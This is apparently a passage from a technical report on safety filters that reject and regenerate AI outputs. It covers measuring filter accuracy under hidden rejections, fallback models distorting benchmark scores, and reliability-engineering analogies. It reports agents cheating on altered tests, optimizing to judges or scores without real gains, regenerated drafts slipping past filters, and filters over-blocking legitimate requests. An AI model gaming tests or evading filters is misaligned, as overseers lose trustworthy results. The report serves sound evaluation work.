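In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for some programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. It raised the rate of cheating on the altered tasks slightly more, from 33% to 38%.

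Results from 2026 suggest that the problem persists over longer optimization. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly revised code to improve a score. In 73.8% of runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the score improved without a gain on the real task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review case in which a program rewrote an agent's instructions to satisfy a language-model judge. The agent adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but it became no better at finding defects. This is one engineer's field report on small test suites. The program also optimized instructions for many cases, so a single regenerated answer would face much less optimization pressure.

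Training can similarly push a generator toward borderline outputs before any retry. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) argues that rewarding a generator only for avoiding rejections can have this effect, and proposes rewards that discourage borderline outputs.

### When feedback repairs the draft

The evidence is more encouraging for filters that check actions. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Across five models, the explanation cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that the agent later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%, which still left more than 90% that never recovered. A language-model judge flagged policy violations in 5.6% of runs without the explanation and 6.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent can satisfy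 this kind of rule only by changing the facts, for instance by getting the customer's confirmation, and not by producing text that merely sounds compliant.

Verma and colleagues found that agents never switched to a different unsafe tool call in 31 revisions after a block. This is reassuring, but 31 cases are too few to rule out a rate of several percent. Blocking alone reduced unsafe calls to 7.7%, and adding revisions reduced them only slightly further, to 7.1%.

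An agent may not need accurate feedback to become more cautious. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that predicts an action's consequences, blocks risky actions and returns the prediction to the agent. With one model working on digital office tasks, the filter raised a safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the researchers replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, the score rose further, to 88.6, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. At least some of the safety gain therefore came from interrupting the agent. Averaged over the models tested, the full procedure used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without the filter.

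False alarms may be harder to recover from than the independent model implies. In a small exploratory test, *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) followed an agent after a defense had blocked its proposed actions. The agent went on to complete the authorized action after 12 of 13 correct blocks, but after none of the nine mistaken ones. The independent model would have predicted that a retry recovers nearly all nine. An agent that accepts a mistaken denial as correct has no reason to propose the same legitimate action again.

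Operators can rely less on retries by making the first attempt safer. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave a coding agent rules drawn from earlier failures before it started work. The share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and successful completion rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. In the model's terms, this lowers *u*, which reduces leakage without creating hidden rejections.

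A pipeline can also let the generator stop retrying and report the problem. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. With this option, the Monday model could have reported that it couldn't describe the week's tickets acceptably, and the sales program would have received that message instead of a report with the threat removed.

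## How can a filter's accuracy be measured when rejections are hidden?

The retry examples assumed a filter that catches 90% of unsafe drafts and wrongly rejects 1% of safe ones. In practice an operator has to estimate both rates, and can't do so from the passed drafts alone. Suppose the Monday pipeline produces 10,000 first drafts, of which 200 are unsafe.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
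| Unsafe drafts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe drafts | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

If the pipeline discards whatever the filter rejects, a safety team can review only the 9,722 drafts that passed. It finds 20 unsafe ones, or 0.21%. A good filter could produce that rate, but so could a useless filter given much safer drafts. If only 21 of the 10,000 drafts were unsafe and the filter rejected 278 at random, about 20 unsafe drafts would pass, giving the same 0.21% and the same block rate.

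The team could tell which filter it has by reading the rejected drafts. With the good filter, 65% of them are unsafe, while the useless filter's 278 rejections would probably include one unsafe draft at most. The team wouldn't need to read them all, because a random sample of ten from the good filter's rejections would have only about a 2 in 100,000 chance of containing no unsafe draft.

### Verification bias

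Medical researchers call this kind of problem verification bias. To evaluate a screening test, they need a definitive diagnosis for each patient, often from a biopsy, but doctors seldom order a biopsy after a negative screening result. A study of only the patients who had biopsies therefore includes most of the cases the test found and few of those it missed, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. The false-positive rate also looks too high, because the study leaves out most healthy patients with negative results.

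A pipeline that hides rejections has the reverse gap, since reviewers see the negatives and not the positives. No formula can fill that gap if the rejected drafts are gone. If the company keeps both groups but reviews a different share of each, it can use the standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983. The team estimates the unsafe share separately among rejected drafts (*a*) and passed drafts (*b*), then scales each up to the full number rejected (*R*) and passed (*P*):

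sensitivity = *aR*/(*aR* + *bP*)

false-positive rate = (1 − *a*)*R*/((1 − *a*)*R* + (1 − *b*)*P*)

Suppose the team reads 100 rejected drafts and finds 65 unsafe, then reads 1,000 passed drafts and finds 2 unsafe. Pooling the two samples gives a sensitivity of 65/67, or 97%, and a false-positive rate of 3.4%. The correction gives 90% and 1.0%, close to the true values.

The correction assumes that, within each group, a draft's chance of review doesn't depend on whether it is unsafe. Random sampling meets this condition, unlike reviewing only the drafts that customers complained about. Masking can also break the condition if the company stored only the rejections that ended a request, because the sample would then contain only requests that failed on every attempt, and these may differ greatly from ordinary rejections. Delivered reports aren't a fair sample of passed first drafts either,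 because some are regenerations that the model wrote to get past the filter. The team should therefore sample individual attempts and record each one's attempt number.

Even a fair sample leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the estimate of missed drafts is based on only the two that reviewers found. A 95% interval for the number missed in the whole batch runs from about 2 to 70, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 72% to 99%. If the filter produces scores, the team can start with the passed drafts that scored highest, where misses are likely. If 15 of the 20 missed drafts were among the 400 highest-scoring passed drafts, reading those 400 would find all 15. The team would still need a random sample of the other 9,322, because a filter can give a very low score to a draft it should have rejected.

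Reviewers also make mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when misses are rare. If they labelled 1% of safe drafts unsafe, a full review would add 97 false misses to the 20 real ones and put the sensitivity at about 61%. A second reading of only the 117 or so passed drafts labelled unsafe would correct most of these errors.

### Why a block rate isn't an error rate

A filter's block rate can't replace review, even though reviewing takes time. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. It blocks malicious requests and can also block harmless ones outside an agent's job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice. According to the paper, block rates can point to examples worth investigating, but measuring error rates requires known labels or independently judged samples.

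A block rate counts correct and mistaken rejections together. When Pal and colleagues compared models for use as the filter, the smallest one blocked 51% of the most frequent legitimate queries, while the one they deployed blocked none. The smallest also let through 11% of generic attacks, compared with 15% for the deployed model. On block rate alone, the smallest model would have looked like the better filter, though customers would have found it unusable.

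Changes in the block rate are just as ambiguous. A rise could come from an attack or from a new product feature that the filter doesn't recognize. Some rejections may not involve a safety judgment. At Uber, 2.1% of prompts exceed a length limit and are rejected before they reach the classifier, and Uber monitors these rejections separately. If the Monday pipeline rejected the same share for length and added those rejections to the filter's 2.78%, its block rate would rise by about three-quarters.

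### Planted test cases

An operator can avoid searching for rare misses by planting drafts whose correct label is already known. If the filter catches 180 of 200 planted unsafe drafts, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 85% to 93%, much narrower than the interval from reading 1,100 real drafts.

If a pipeline retries after a rejection, the operator has to take the result of a planted test from the filter's own record. Otherwise, the filter might reject a planted unsafe request and a retry might return an ordinary answer, which the operator would count as a miss. Planting a finished unsafe draft at the filter is also better than planting an unsafe request at the start of the pipeline, because the model might answer the request safely and leave the filter untested. The operator should label planted cases in the logs so that nobody mistakes them for an attack.

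The main weakness is that planted cases may not resemble real ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that the Jev filter blocked 517 of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection from research on attacks against safety-trained models. It blocked 181 of 200 from XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are contrasts to similar-looking safe ones. An operator would have measured a sensitivity of 99.4% with AdvBench and 90.5% with XSTest.

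The gap can be much larger. Pal and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,180 labelled messages and used it to test a version of their filter that had only a list of forbidden requests. It caught 87.2% of the attacks but only 14.5% of the harmless requests outside the agent's job. A planted test containing only attacks would have missed this fault. The way test cases are produced can also limit their variety. The model that Pal and colleagues used to write test messages refused to write the attacks, so they assembled those from templates.

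Uber maintains three pools of test cases for production use: unambiguous examples, attacks and difficult cases, and samples from real traffic. A new version of the filter's rules must meet set thresholds on all three. Uber keeps variants of the same attack together so that nobody tunes the filter on one variant and tests it on another.

Operators can measure a filter's false alarms by planting cases they know are harmless and counting how many it blocks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test of how often Claude Fable 5's filter blocked harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. The test used Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. The resulting rates apply only to that mix of questions at that time, and they would be a poor estimate of the false alarm rate on a company's sales reports.

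With the filter's sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f* from planted cases, the block rate *r* becomes useful after all. Epidemiologists correct the results of imperfect tests with a formula that here gives the share of drafts that are unsafe:

*u* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

For the Monday filter, this is (0.0278 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 2%. When unsafe drafts are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate *f*. If *f* had been wrongly measured as 2% on the planted cases, the estimate would fall to 0.9%.

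### Comparison with a second filter

A second filter can run on the same drafts without affecting what the pipeline delivers. Reviewers read what it flags and use the confirmed cases to test the first filter. Suppose the second filter catches 160 of 200 unsafe drafts, and the first filter also caught 144 of those 160. The first filter's estimated sensitivity is then 144/160, or 90%. If that estimate holds and each filter also wrongly rejected 98 safe drafts, reviewers would have to read at most 392 drafts to judge everything that either filter flagged.

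This estimate is right only if the two filters make their mistakes independently. If both tended to miss threats in quotation marks, for example, the first filter might have caught 156 of the same 160 drafts. Its estimated sensitivity would then be 97.5%, even though it still missed 20 unsafe drafts. Iyengar found that many wrong answers fooled most of eight language-model judges, so shared mistakes are a realistic worry. A second filter built on a different kind of model, or with different rules, would probably help.

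Uber's procedure partly guards against shared mistakes. A stronger model judges production examples without seeing the filter's decision, and an independent review then covers the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. Pal and colleagues don't treat a disagreement as an error in itself, since either the filter or the model could be wrong. Uber also runs new rules on live traffic in "shadow mode", where their decisions have no effect, and compares those decisions with the current rules' decisions. Using these methods, Pal and colleagues report that the filter blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and allows less than 2% of the others.

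The second filter also has to run on every draft. If it runs only on drafts that passed the first filter, it can find misses but not false alarms. Running it only on rejected drafts takes less compute, but it then can't find any misses, so its verdicts can't be used to measure the first filter's sensitivity.

### Counting each outcome separately

The Jev study is a good example of this record-keeping. Cognetti and Krishnamachari sorted every prompt into one of four final outcomes, so the counts in each row add up to the total of 720 harmful or 250 safe prompts.

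| Pipeline and prompts | Input blocked | Model refused | Output blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, harmful | – | 193 | – | 527 |
| No filter, safe | – | 3 | – | 247 |
| Input filter, harmful | 698 | 5 | – | 17 |
| Input filter, safe | 24 | 3 | – | 223 |
| Tiered filter, harmful | 661 | 12 | 7 | 40 |
| Tiered filter, safe | 1 | 3 | 6 | 240 |

Counting rejections separately at each stage shows what that stage contributes, which a single total of unanswered prompts would hide. Without the output check, the tiered pipeline would have delivered the 13 answers that the check blocked. It would have answered 47 harmful prompts instead of 40 and left four safe prompts unanswered instead of ten. An operator might reasonably decide that stopping seven answers to harmful prompts isn't worth losing six answers to safe ones.

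The researchers could make these comparisons because they had stored the model's answer to every prompt, including those the filter would have blocked. They also ran the output check on all 774 answers that weren't refusals, though the tiered pipeline needed it for only 79. This avoided verification bias because they had a result for every case, whatever the filter decided. A live service could do the same offline with a sample of blocked prompts.

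The stored scores also showed that the tiered pipeline and the input filter had been compared unfairly. The tiered pipeline left far fewer safe prompts unanswered, but it also had looser thresholds. When the researchers loosened the input filter to match the tiered pipeline's rate of 4.0% of safe prompts unanswered, the model answered 4.6% of harmful prompts, against 5.6% with the tiered pipeline. Tuned thresholds can also perform worse on other data. Those chosen to leave no more than 10% of safe prompts unanswered on one part of the data left 14% unanswered on the rest.

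The labels still need checking. An "answered" prompt didn't necessarily get harmful help. One author read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and judged six of them safe. The study identified refusals by searching for 14 typical phrases, and one of the three "refusals" of safe prompts was actually a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. The pipeline made only one attempt per prompt. With retries, the company would need the same four counts for every attempt, because the final outcomes alone would again hide the filter's rejections.

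### When a filter changes a model's test score

Hidden rejections distort tests of models as well as tests of filters. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, scores rejected answers like any others by default. UK AISI warns that a rejected answer typically scores zero, which makes it indistinguishable from a failure at the task. A test of hacking ability could therefore rate a capable model as harmless because a filter blocked it. If a fallback model answers instead, the original model's score includes the fallback's work.

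An evaluator can make rejections stand out by turning on `fail_on_refusal`. A rejection then ends the task with an error that names the model and the category of the rejection. By default, the first such error stops the whole evaluation, so the evaluator needs a second option to record the failed task and continue. `fail_on_refusal` also covers the model that grades the answers, unless the evaluator exempts it.

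Retries can also hide rejections here. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a rejected step up to three times by default, so even with `fail_on_refusal` the task fails only after four rejections in a row. Inspect still counts the earlier ones. An outside agent program that runs in the same process and catches every exception can suppress the error entirely.

For fallbacks, Inspect records the requested model, the model that answered, and how many requests the substitute handled. It totals these for each task, including requests from sub-agents and graders, so an evaluator can identify every task in which a substitute answered. When sticky routing sends a later turn straight to the substitute, Inspect records a fallback with an empty list of handoffs, so the evaluator can distinguish new rejections from the continuing effects of earlier ones.

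The evaluator still has to choose a scoring rule. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company ran the model with a fallback in June 2026 because the filter rejected so many biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI also used a fallback for the next version, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with the tasks that used the fallback counted normally and counted as failures. The last column below leaves those tasks out and is calculated from the published figures.

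| Test | Tasks with fallback | Counted normally | Counted as failures | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |

On SRE Bench, the highest score is almost four times the lowest, though all three scores come from the same run. None of them measures what Fable 5.1 could do without the filter. It solved 28 of the 67 tasks it completed without help. Its unfiltered score would be 10.7% if it could have solved none of the other 195 tasks, and 85.1% if it could have solved all of them. On Terminal-Bench, the same limits are 79.0% and 87.6%, so the choice of rule matters much less. Leaving tasks out can bias the score because the filter decides which tasks remain, and those may be easier or harder than the others.

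A customer who plans to use the same fallback may care most about the first score, because it describes the service they would get. Artificial Analysis (2026) took this approach with Claude Fable 5 and published a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 4.8 was used as the fallback on about 8% of tasks overall, 9% of Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult academic questions), and only 2% of a test of workplace tasks.

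A blended score still allows a comparison with the fallback model. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. Opus 4.8 answered the diverted questions in both cases, so nearly all of the lead must come from the other 91%, where Fable 5's lead would average close to 8 points or more. Comparisons with other companies' models are less clear, because nobody knows how Fable 5 would have done on the diverted questions.

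In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens. The June figure was a share of tasks, and a short science question counts as a whole task but adds few tokens. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the filter had become half as strict.

Another approach is to compare all the models on only the tasks that the filter left alone. The evaluators who ran Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, did this for Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these tasks, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the filter had diverted some of the work, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that the filter diverted about 15% of the tasks, but the article says about 35%, so the figures may not all cover the same set of runs.

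By November, that test's leaderboard left out the affected tasks for only one model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2's covered 113 because nine had used a fallback. Astra led by 5.5 points on a measure that gives partial credit. If Fable 5.2 had averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, perfect marks on the other nine would have added 3.7 points, so the exclusion alone wouldn't explain the lead, though it could if more tasks were excluded or the scores were closer.

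Publishing the number of rejections next to each score would make these problems much easier to spot. Mowshowitz asks for a "hit safeguard %" for each benchmark in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*. On ProgramBench, a programming test, that figure would have been 100% for Fable 5, so any score obtained with a fallback would have come entirely from Opus 4.8. Even a count of zero would help, because it would rule out the filter as the cause of a poor score.

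Scores also need a date, because a company can change the filter while the model stays the same. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter, its score on a software engineering test fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*. The filter was sending more harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3% on its own. To cause this drop, the filter would have had to divert about half of the test's tasks, assuming the diverted tasks were of average difficulty and the first release had diverted hardly any.

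## What has reliability engineering learned about faults that are masked?

Computers that recover from their own faults are much older than safety filters, and their designers had the same problem. A machine that masks every fault looks healthy until a fault occurs that it can't mask. Most of the remedies keep the recovery but also report the fault to somebody other than the caller.

### From fault to failure

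*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the field's standard terms. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

Suppose a programmer gets the leap-year rule wrong in the code that calculates overdue interest. The mistake is the fault, and it lies dormant until 29 February. On that day it puts a wrong balance into memory, which is the error. If the balance then appears in a customer's report, the system has failed. If the program overwrites the balance before using it, the error causes no failure.

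The chain repeats at each level of a system, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. When the model in the Monday pipeline quoted the threat, it failed by the filter's standard, and that failure was a fault in the pipeline. Regeneration stopped the fault from spreading, so no failure reached the sales program.

It is harder to say whether the second report was correct service. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure by the system's function, meaning what people want it to do, rather than by its written specification. They accept that people may disagree about whether a failure occurred. The vague report complies with a specification that only rules out violent content, but if the system's purpose is to tell the sales manager what happened with the customer, the report is a failure too, and an "unsignaled" one, because no warning came with it.

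### What masking uses up

Masking depends on spare capacity. An aircraft might have three identical computers and a circuit that passes on whatever answer at least two of them agree on. If one computer breaks, the output stays correct and shows no sign of the failure. If a second breaks, the circuit may have no correct majority to pass on.

Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a "possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy". Practical designs therefore usually detect the fault as well as masking it, so that someone can repair it.

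Suppose each computer has a 1% chance of breaking in any month. If a mechanic replaces broken computers at the end of every month, the chance that two break in the same month during a year is about 0.36%. If nobody learns of the first break, the chance that at least two break over the year is about 3.6%. The tenfold difference comes entirely from telling the mechanic, since the computers are equally reliable in both cases.

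A pipeline's spare capacity is the number of attempts it has left. This margin can shrink unnoticed even though nothing wears out. In the earlier retry figures, a filter that had become much too strict rejected 31% of drafts, but only 0.3% of requests failed.

Avižienis and colleagues also separate fault tolerance, which a system does by itself, from maintenance, which needs an outside agent such as a repairer. They call a system "closed" if nobody can practically remove its faults, as with the hardware of a deep space probe. An operator who keeps no record of rejections is in a similar position, even though an engineer could reach the filter's settings in minutes.

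### Recovery blocks

The recovery block, a way of structuring programs that researchers at Newcastle University developed in the 1970s, is a close ancestor of the loop of generating, filtering and regenerating. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace it to a 1975 paper. In a reprint of that paper, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, Randell (1978) aimed the method at design mistakes left in software as well as at occasional hardware malfunctions.

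Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, describes the method in detail. The program runs a primary routine and saves the old value of each outside variable just before changing it. An acceptance test then checks the result. If the result fails the test, or the routine crashes or exceeds a time limit, the program restores the saved values and runs an alternate routine. If every alternate fails, the whole block fails, and any larger block around it begins its own recovery. A block for sorting a list could look like this:

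```
ensure   the list is in order and its sum is unchanged
by       the newest sorting routine
else by  an older sorting routine
else by  a slow, simple sorting routine
else     error
```

Each part has a counterpart in the Monday pipeline.

| Recovery block | Monday pipeline |
|---|---|
| Primary routine | The model's first draft |
| Acceptance test | The safety filter |
| Restoring the saved values | Discarding the draft and returning to the original request |
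| Alternate routine | Regeneration, or fallback to another model |
| Error after the last alternate | "No report available" |
| Error log | Nothing, unless a developer adds one |

In Melliar-Smith's account, the program hides all evidence of the failure from the next alternate but can keep a detailed log for later analysis. If the alternate succeeds, the failure is recorded nowhere else. The simple loop shown earlier instead passes the reason for the rejection to the next attempt and keeps no log.

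The log also helps engineers find faults in the acceptance test, because it records spurious rejections and crashes of the test itself. Wrong results that the test accepted are harder to find, and a safety team that reads only rejected drafts has the same problem.

Alternates don't have to produce equally good results. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, a program tries to add an item to a list. Later alternates may lose the item, the old list or both, and they issue a warning about what was lost. The regenerated Monday report resembles the output of an alternate that lost an item, but without the warning.

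Shrivastava and Akinpelu point out in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks* that a shared acceptance test can be only as strict as the weakest alternate allows. If the Monday pipeline accepts a vague report as a last resort, its common filter can't require every report to mention every serious ticket. They solve this by giving the primary routine its own stricter test. A pipeline could do the same with the first draft, and attach a note to any report that passed only the weaker test.

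### How much a weak test lets through

The test in the sorting example is designed to take little computation. It checks only that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input, so it would accept a faulty routine that turned 5, 1, 3 into 2, 3, 4. Similarly, a filter that looks only for violent language would accept a report that leaves out the incident.

Melliar-Smith calculated what happens when recovery blocks contain other recovery blocks. Let *f* be the small probability that a section of code introduces an error, *g* the probability that the acceptance test misses an error, and *M* the number of inner blocks whose results each block uses. To a close approximation, the probability *E* that a block delivers an undetected error is

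*E* = *g*(*f* + *M* × *E* of an inner block)

The formula doesn't include the number of alternates, and having more than two routines in total makes almost no difference. The formula gives the following results for a test that misses one error in ten.

| Block | Undetected errors with 5 inner blocks | Undetected errors with 20 inner blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Innermost | 0.10*f* | 0.10*f* |
| One level out | 0.15*f* | 0.30*f* |
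| Two levels out | 0.175*f* | 0.70*f* |
| Three levels out | 0.1875*f* | 1.50*f* |

With five inner blocks, the probability levels off at 0.2*f*. With 20, it keeps growing, because each block takes in more missed errors than its own test removes. The change from levelling off to growing happens at *gM* = 1. The tests still help with 20 blocks, since errors would accumulate much faster without them. But the probability would also keep growing for a main agent that combined the work of 20 sub-agents, even with the same filter checking every output.

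These figures assume that the routines and the tests fail independently. Melliar-Smith considered this unrealistic for some faults, especially design mistakes, and concluded that recovery blocks alone could not make flight control reliable enough. Knight and Leveson later tested the assumption with 27 separately written versions of one program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Falling back to a second language model has the same weakness, as the correlation between Llama and Gemma on mathematics problems suggested.

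### Actions that can't be undone

A recovery block works only if the program can restore the earlier state. Johnson, in *Software Design Techniques*, asks what happens if the failed module has side effects, for instance on equipment it controls. A pipeline that can discard a draft still can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

When programs exchange information but recover without coordination, a single error can also leave all of them unable to recover. Randell's paper named this problem the domino effect. Suppose one agent summarizes the support tickets and another uses the summary to draft a reply to the customer. If a filter rejects the summary, the pipeline has to undo the second agent's work too. If the second agent had already sent something back to the first, the first must return to an even earlier point.

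Randell's answer was the "conversation", in which a group of programs share a starting point and none may leave it until all have passed their tests. In a pipeline, this would mean holding back the summary and the reply until the filter had checked both. A log of each rejection is especially useful here because it shows which later work depended on rejected material.

### Corrected memory errors

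Computer memory has the most thoroughly studied form of masking. Bits in memory occasionally change by themselves, so many servers use error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. A common arrangement adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single wrong bit and detect any two.

If a program reads a word with one wrong bit, the hardware returns the corrected value and the program continues normally. The hardware also reports the event to the operating system, which can log it. An overseer can then find the error in the log, even though it was hidden from the program that made the read.

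Without error correction, a memory error goes undetected. Robin Harris, quoted in *DRAM Error Rates* (2009), says the user may instead see symptoms such as a "file not found" message, corrupted data or a crash, with no indication that memory was the cause.

The logs let researchers study these errors on a large scale. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) analyzed two and a half years of memory errors on Google's servers. According to Harris, the mean was 3,751 corrected errors per memory module per year, hundreds to thousands of times more than people had expected. That is about ten a day, none of them visible to the programs running on those servers.

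A small share of modules produces most of the errors, so the mean is misleading. StorageMojo's *DRAM errors soft and hard* (2012) summarizes a later study by Hwang, Stefanovici and Schroeder, which covered 20,000 Google servers and three scientific computing installations. Hard errors, which come from damaged hardware, were common. Some damaged locations had become prone to errors without being permanently stuck, and their errors may have depended on how programs used them.

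A thousand corrected errors can therefore come from a thousand separate accidents or from one bad cell that a program reads a thousand times. Counting errors instead of faults may lead to the wrong conclusion about the memory. Counting rejections can mislead in the same way, even if the overseer counts affected requests instead of attempts. If the ticket with the threat stayed in the customer's file for four weeks, and the filter rejected two drafts each Monday, the log would show eight rejections on four requests, all with one cause.

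Corrected errors are also a warning sign of uncorrectable ones. A damaged cell uses up its word's protection, so one more wrong bit in the same word causes an error that the hardware can't correct. In the Google data, modules with corrected errors were much more likely to have an uncorrectable one, although most of them didn't have one in any given month.

Such a warning helps operators decide which modules to watch first, even if it is usually wrong about any single module. If corrected errors raised a module's monthly risk from 0.05% to 1%, to use invented figures, 99 out of 100 of those modules would still get through the month without trouble. The relationship may also change as the hardware does. In *Revisiting Memory Errors in Large-Scale Production Data Centers*, Meza, Wu and colleagues later analyzed Facebook's whole fleet of servers for trends in newer systems. No comparable field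 study shows whether masked rejections predict unsafe output, and one would need records of both.

Engineers may disagree about whether a corrected bit is an error. Melliar-Smith notes that if one treats the correction circuit as a normal part of the memory, a single wrong bit is routine and only two wrong bits count as an error. A pipeline developer could likewise treat a rejection followed by a successful retry as routine. Counting these events is useful whether or not one calls them errors.

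### Gray failure

A system can fail for its users while its own monitors report that it is healthy. Huang and colleagues called this gray failure in 2017, drawing on experience with Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its defining feature is differential observability, meaning that one observer detects a problem that another misses. For example, a faulty network switch might drop a small share of data. The short messages that monitoring software uses to check each server mostly get through, while applications that send far more data slow down or fail.

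With a caller and an overseer, there are four combinations.

| | Overseer sees a problem | Overseer sees no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Caller sees a problem | Ordinary failure | Gray failure |
| Caller sees no problem | Masked and reported | Masked and unreported |

A corrected memory error belongs in the lower left cell, and the Monday rejection belongs in the lower right if the company keeps no log. Huang and colleagues described how a system typically first suppresses minor faults, then degrades in ways that users notice but its monitors don't detect, and finally fails outright.

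A pipeline could follow the same course. Suppose an update makes the filter reject any mention of an injury. At first, a few regenerated reports leave out minor accidents, and nobody notices. Later, sales managers complain that the reports have become vague, but the operator's screen still shows nearly every request succeeding. The pipeline fails outright only when the filter rejects every attempt on many requests.

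Huang and colleagues recommended narrowing the gap between the failures a monitor detects and those that affect the application. For the Monday pipeline, this could mean comparing a sample of delivered reports with their source tickets. The operator would then find missing incidents, whether a rejection, a model's caution or an ordinary mistake had removed them.

### Retries on top of retries

Masking faults with retries at several layers can multiply the number of model calls. Suppose the company's application code calls a gateway, which calls a validation library, and each layer makes up to three attempts. A request that the filter always rejects then leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 model calls. With *n* layers that each allow *k* attempts, the maximum is *k*^*n*.

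This may not show up in any single layer's records. The library records three rejections and returns one error. The gateway counts three errors, and so does the application, but each of the application's errors represents nine model calls.

If the company runs 1,000 reports a night and the updated filter rejects the same 100 on every attempt, those 100 need 27 calls each and the other 900 need one each, for a total of 3,600 calls. If only one layer retried, the total would be 1,200. With a limit of 3,000 calls a night, the nested retries could use up the limit before all the reports that the filter would accept had run. The remaining reports would then fail as well, and each layer might retry them too.

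Nested retries also increase leakage. The always-unsafe request that got past the filter 41% of the time in five attempts would get past it 94% of the time in 27 attempts.

The usual remedy is to let only one layer retry and have the others treat its result as final. The error must then show that a filter made the decision and that an inner layer has already retried, because the outer layers may retry after a generic error.

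### Counting demands on safety systems

Chemical and nuclear plants have automatic systems that shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. Each time such a system has to act is called a demand. Plants count demands even when the system works correctly and nobody is hurt.

If a shutdown system fails on one demand in 100 and faces one demand every ten years, an accident should occur about once in 1,000 years. If something upstream deteriorates and demands rise to two a year, the expected interval between accidents falls to 50 years. The shutdown system works as well as before, and the plant may go a long time without an accident, so operators could detect the change only by counting demands. The same reasoning applies to a filter that misses a fixed share of unsafe drafts.

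The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, a guide to safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants, sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 includes demands on safety systems, and Tier 4 covers how well a site maintains its safety practices. Tiers 1 and 2 are meant for public reporting, and Tiers 3 and 4 mainly for a company's own use. This split is sensible because a site with more safety systems may record more demands without being more dangerous. Rejection counts from two companies with different filters would be hard to compare for the same reason.

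US nuclear rules go further and require plants to report many such events to the regulator. Under section 50.73 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, a plant generally has 60 days to report any manual or automatic activation of certain safety systems, such as the one that shuts down the reactor. The rule exempts activations that were part of a planned test or operating sequence.

False alarms are not generally exempt. The rule exempts an "invalid" activation, one that didn't respond to real plant conditions, only if the system was properly out of service or had already done its job. The plant may report most other invalid activations by telephone instead of in writing, but an invalid shutdown of a running reactor requires a written report. The regulator therefore learns of both real demands and false alarms, and can tell them apart.

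### Where the analogy breaks down

A corrected memory bit is identical to the original, so the program doesn't need to be notified, but a regenerated draft is a different text and may omit something the reader needed. Reporting corrections only to the overseer works well for memory, but that doesn't show what a pipeline should report to its caller. When the new draft may leave something out, the recovery block that warns about a lost item is a closer model.

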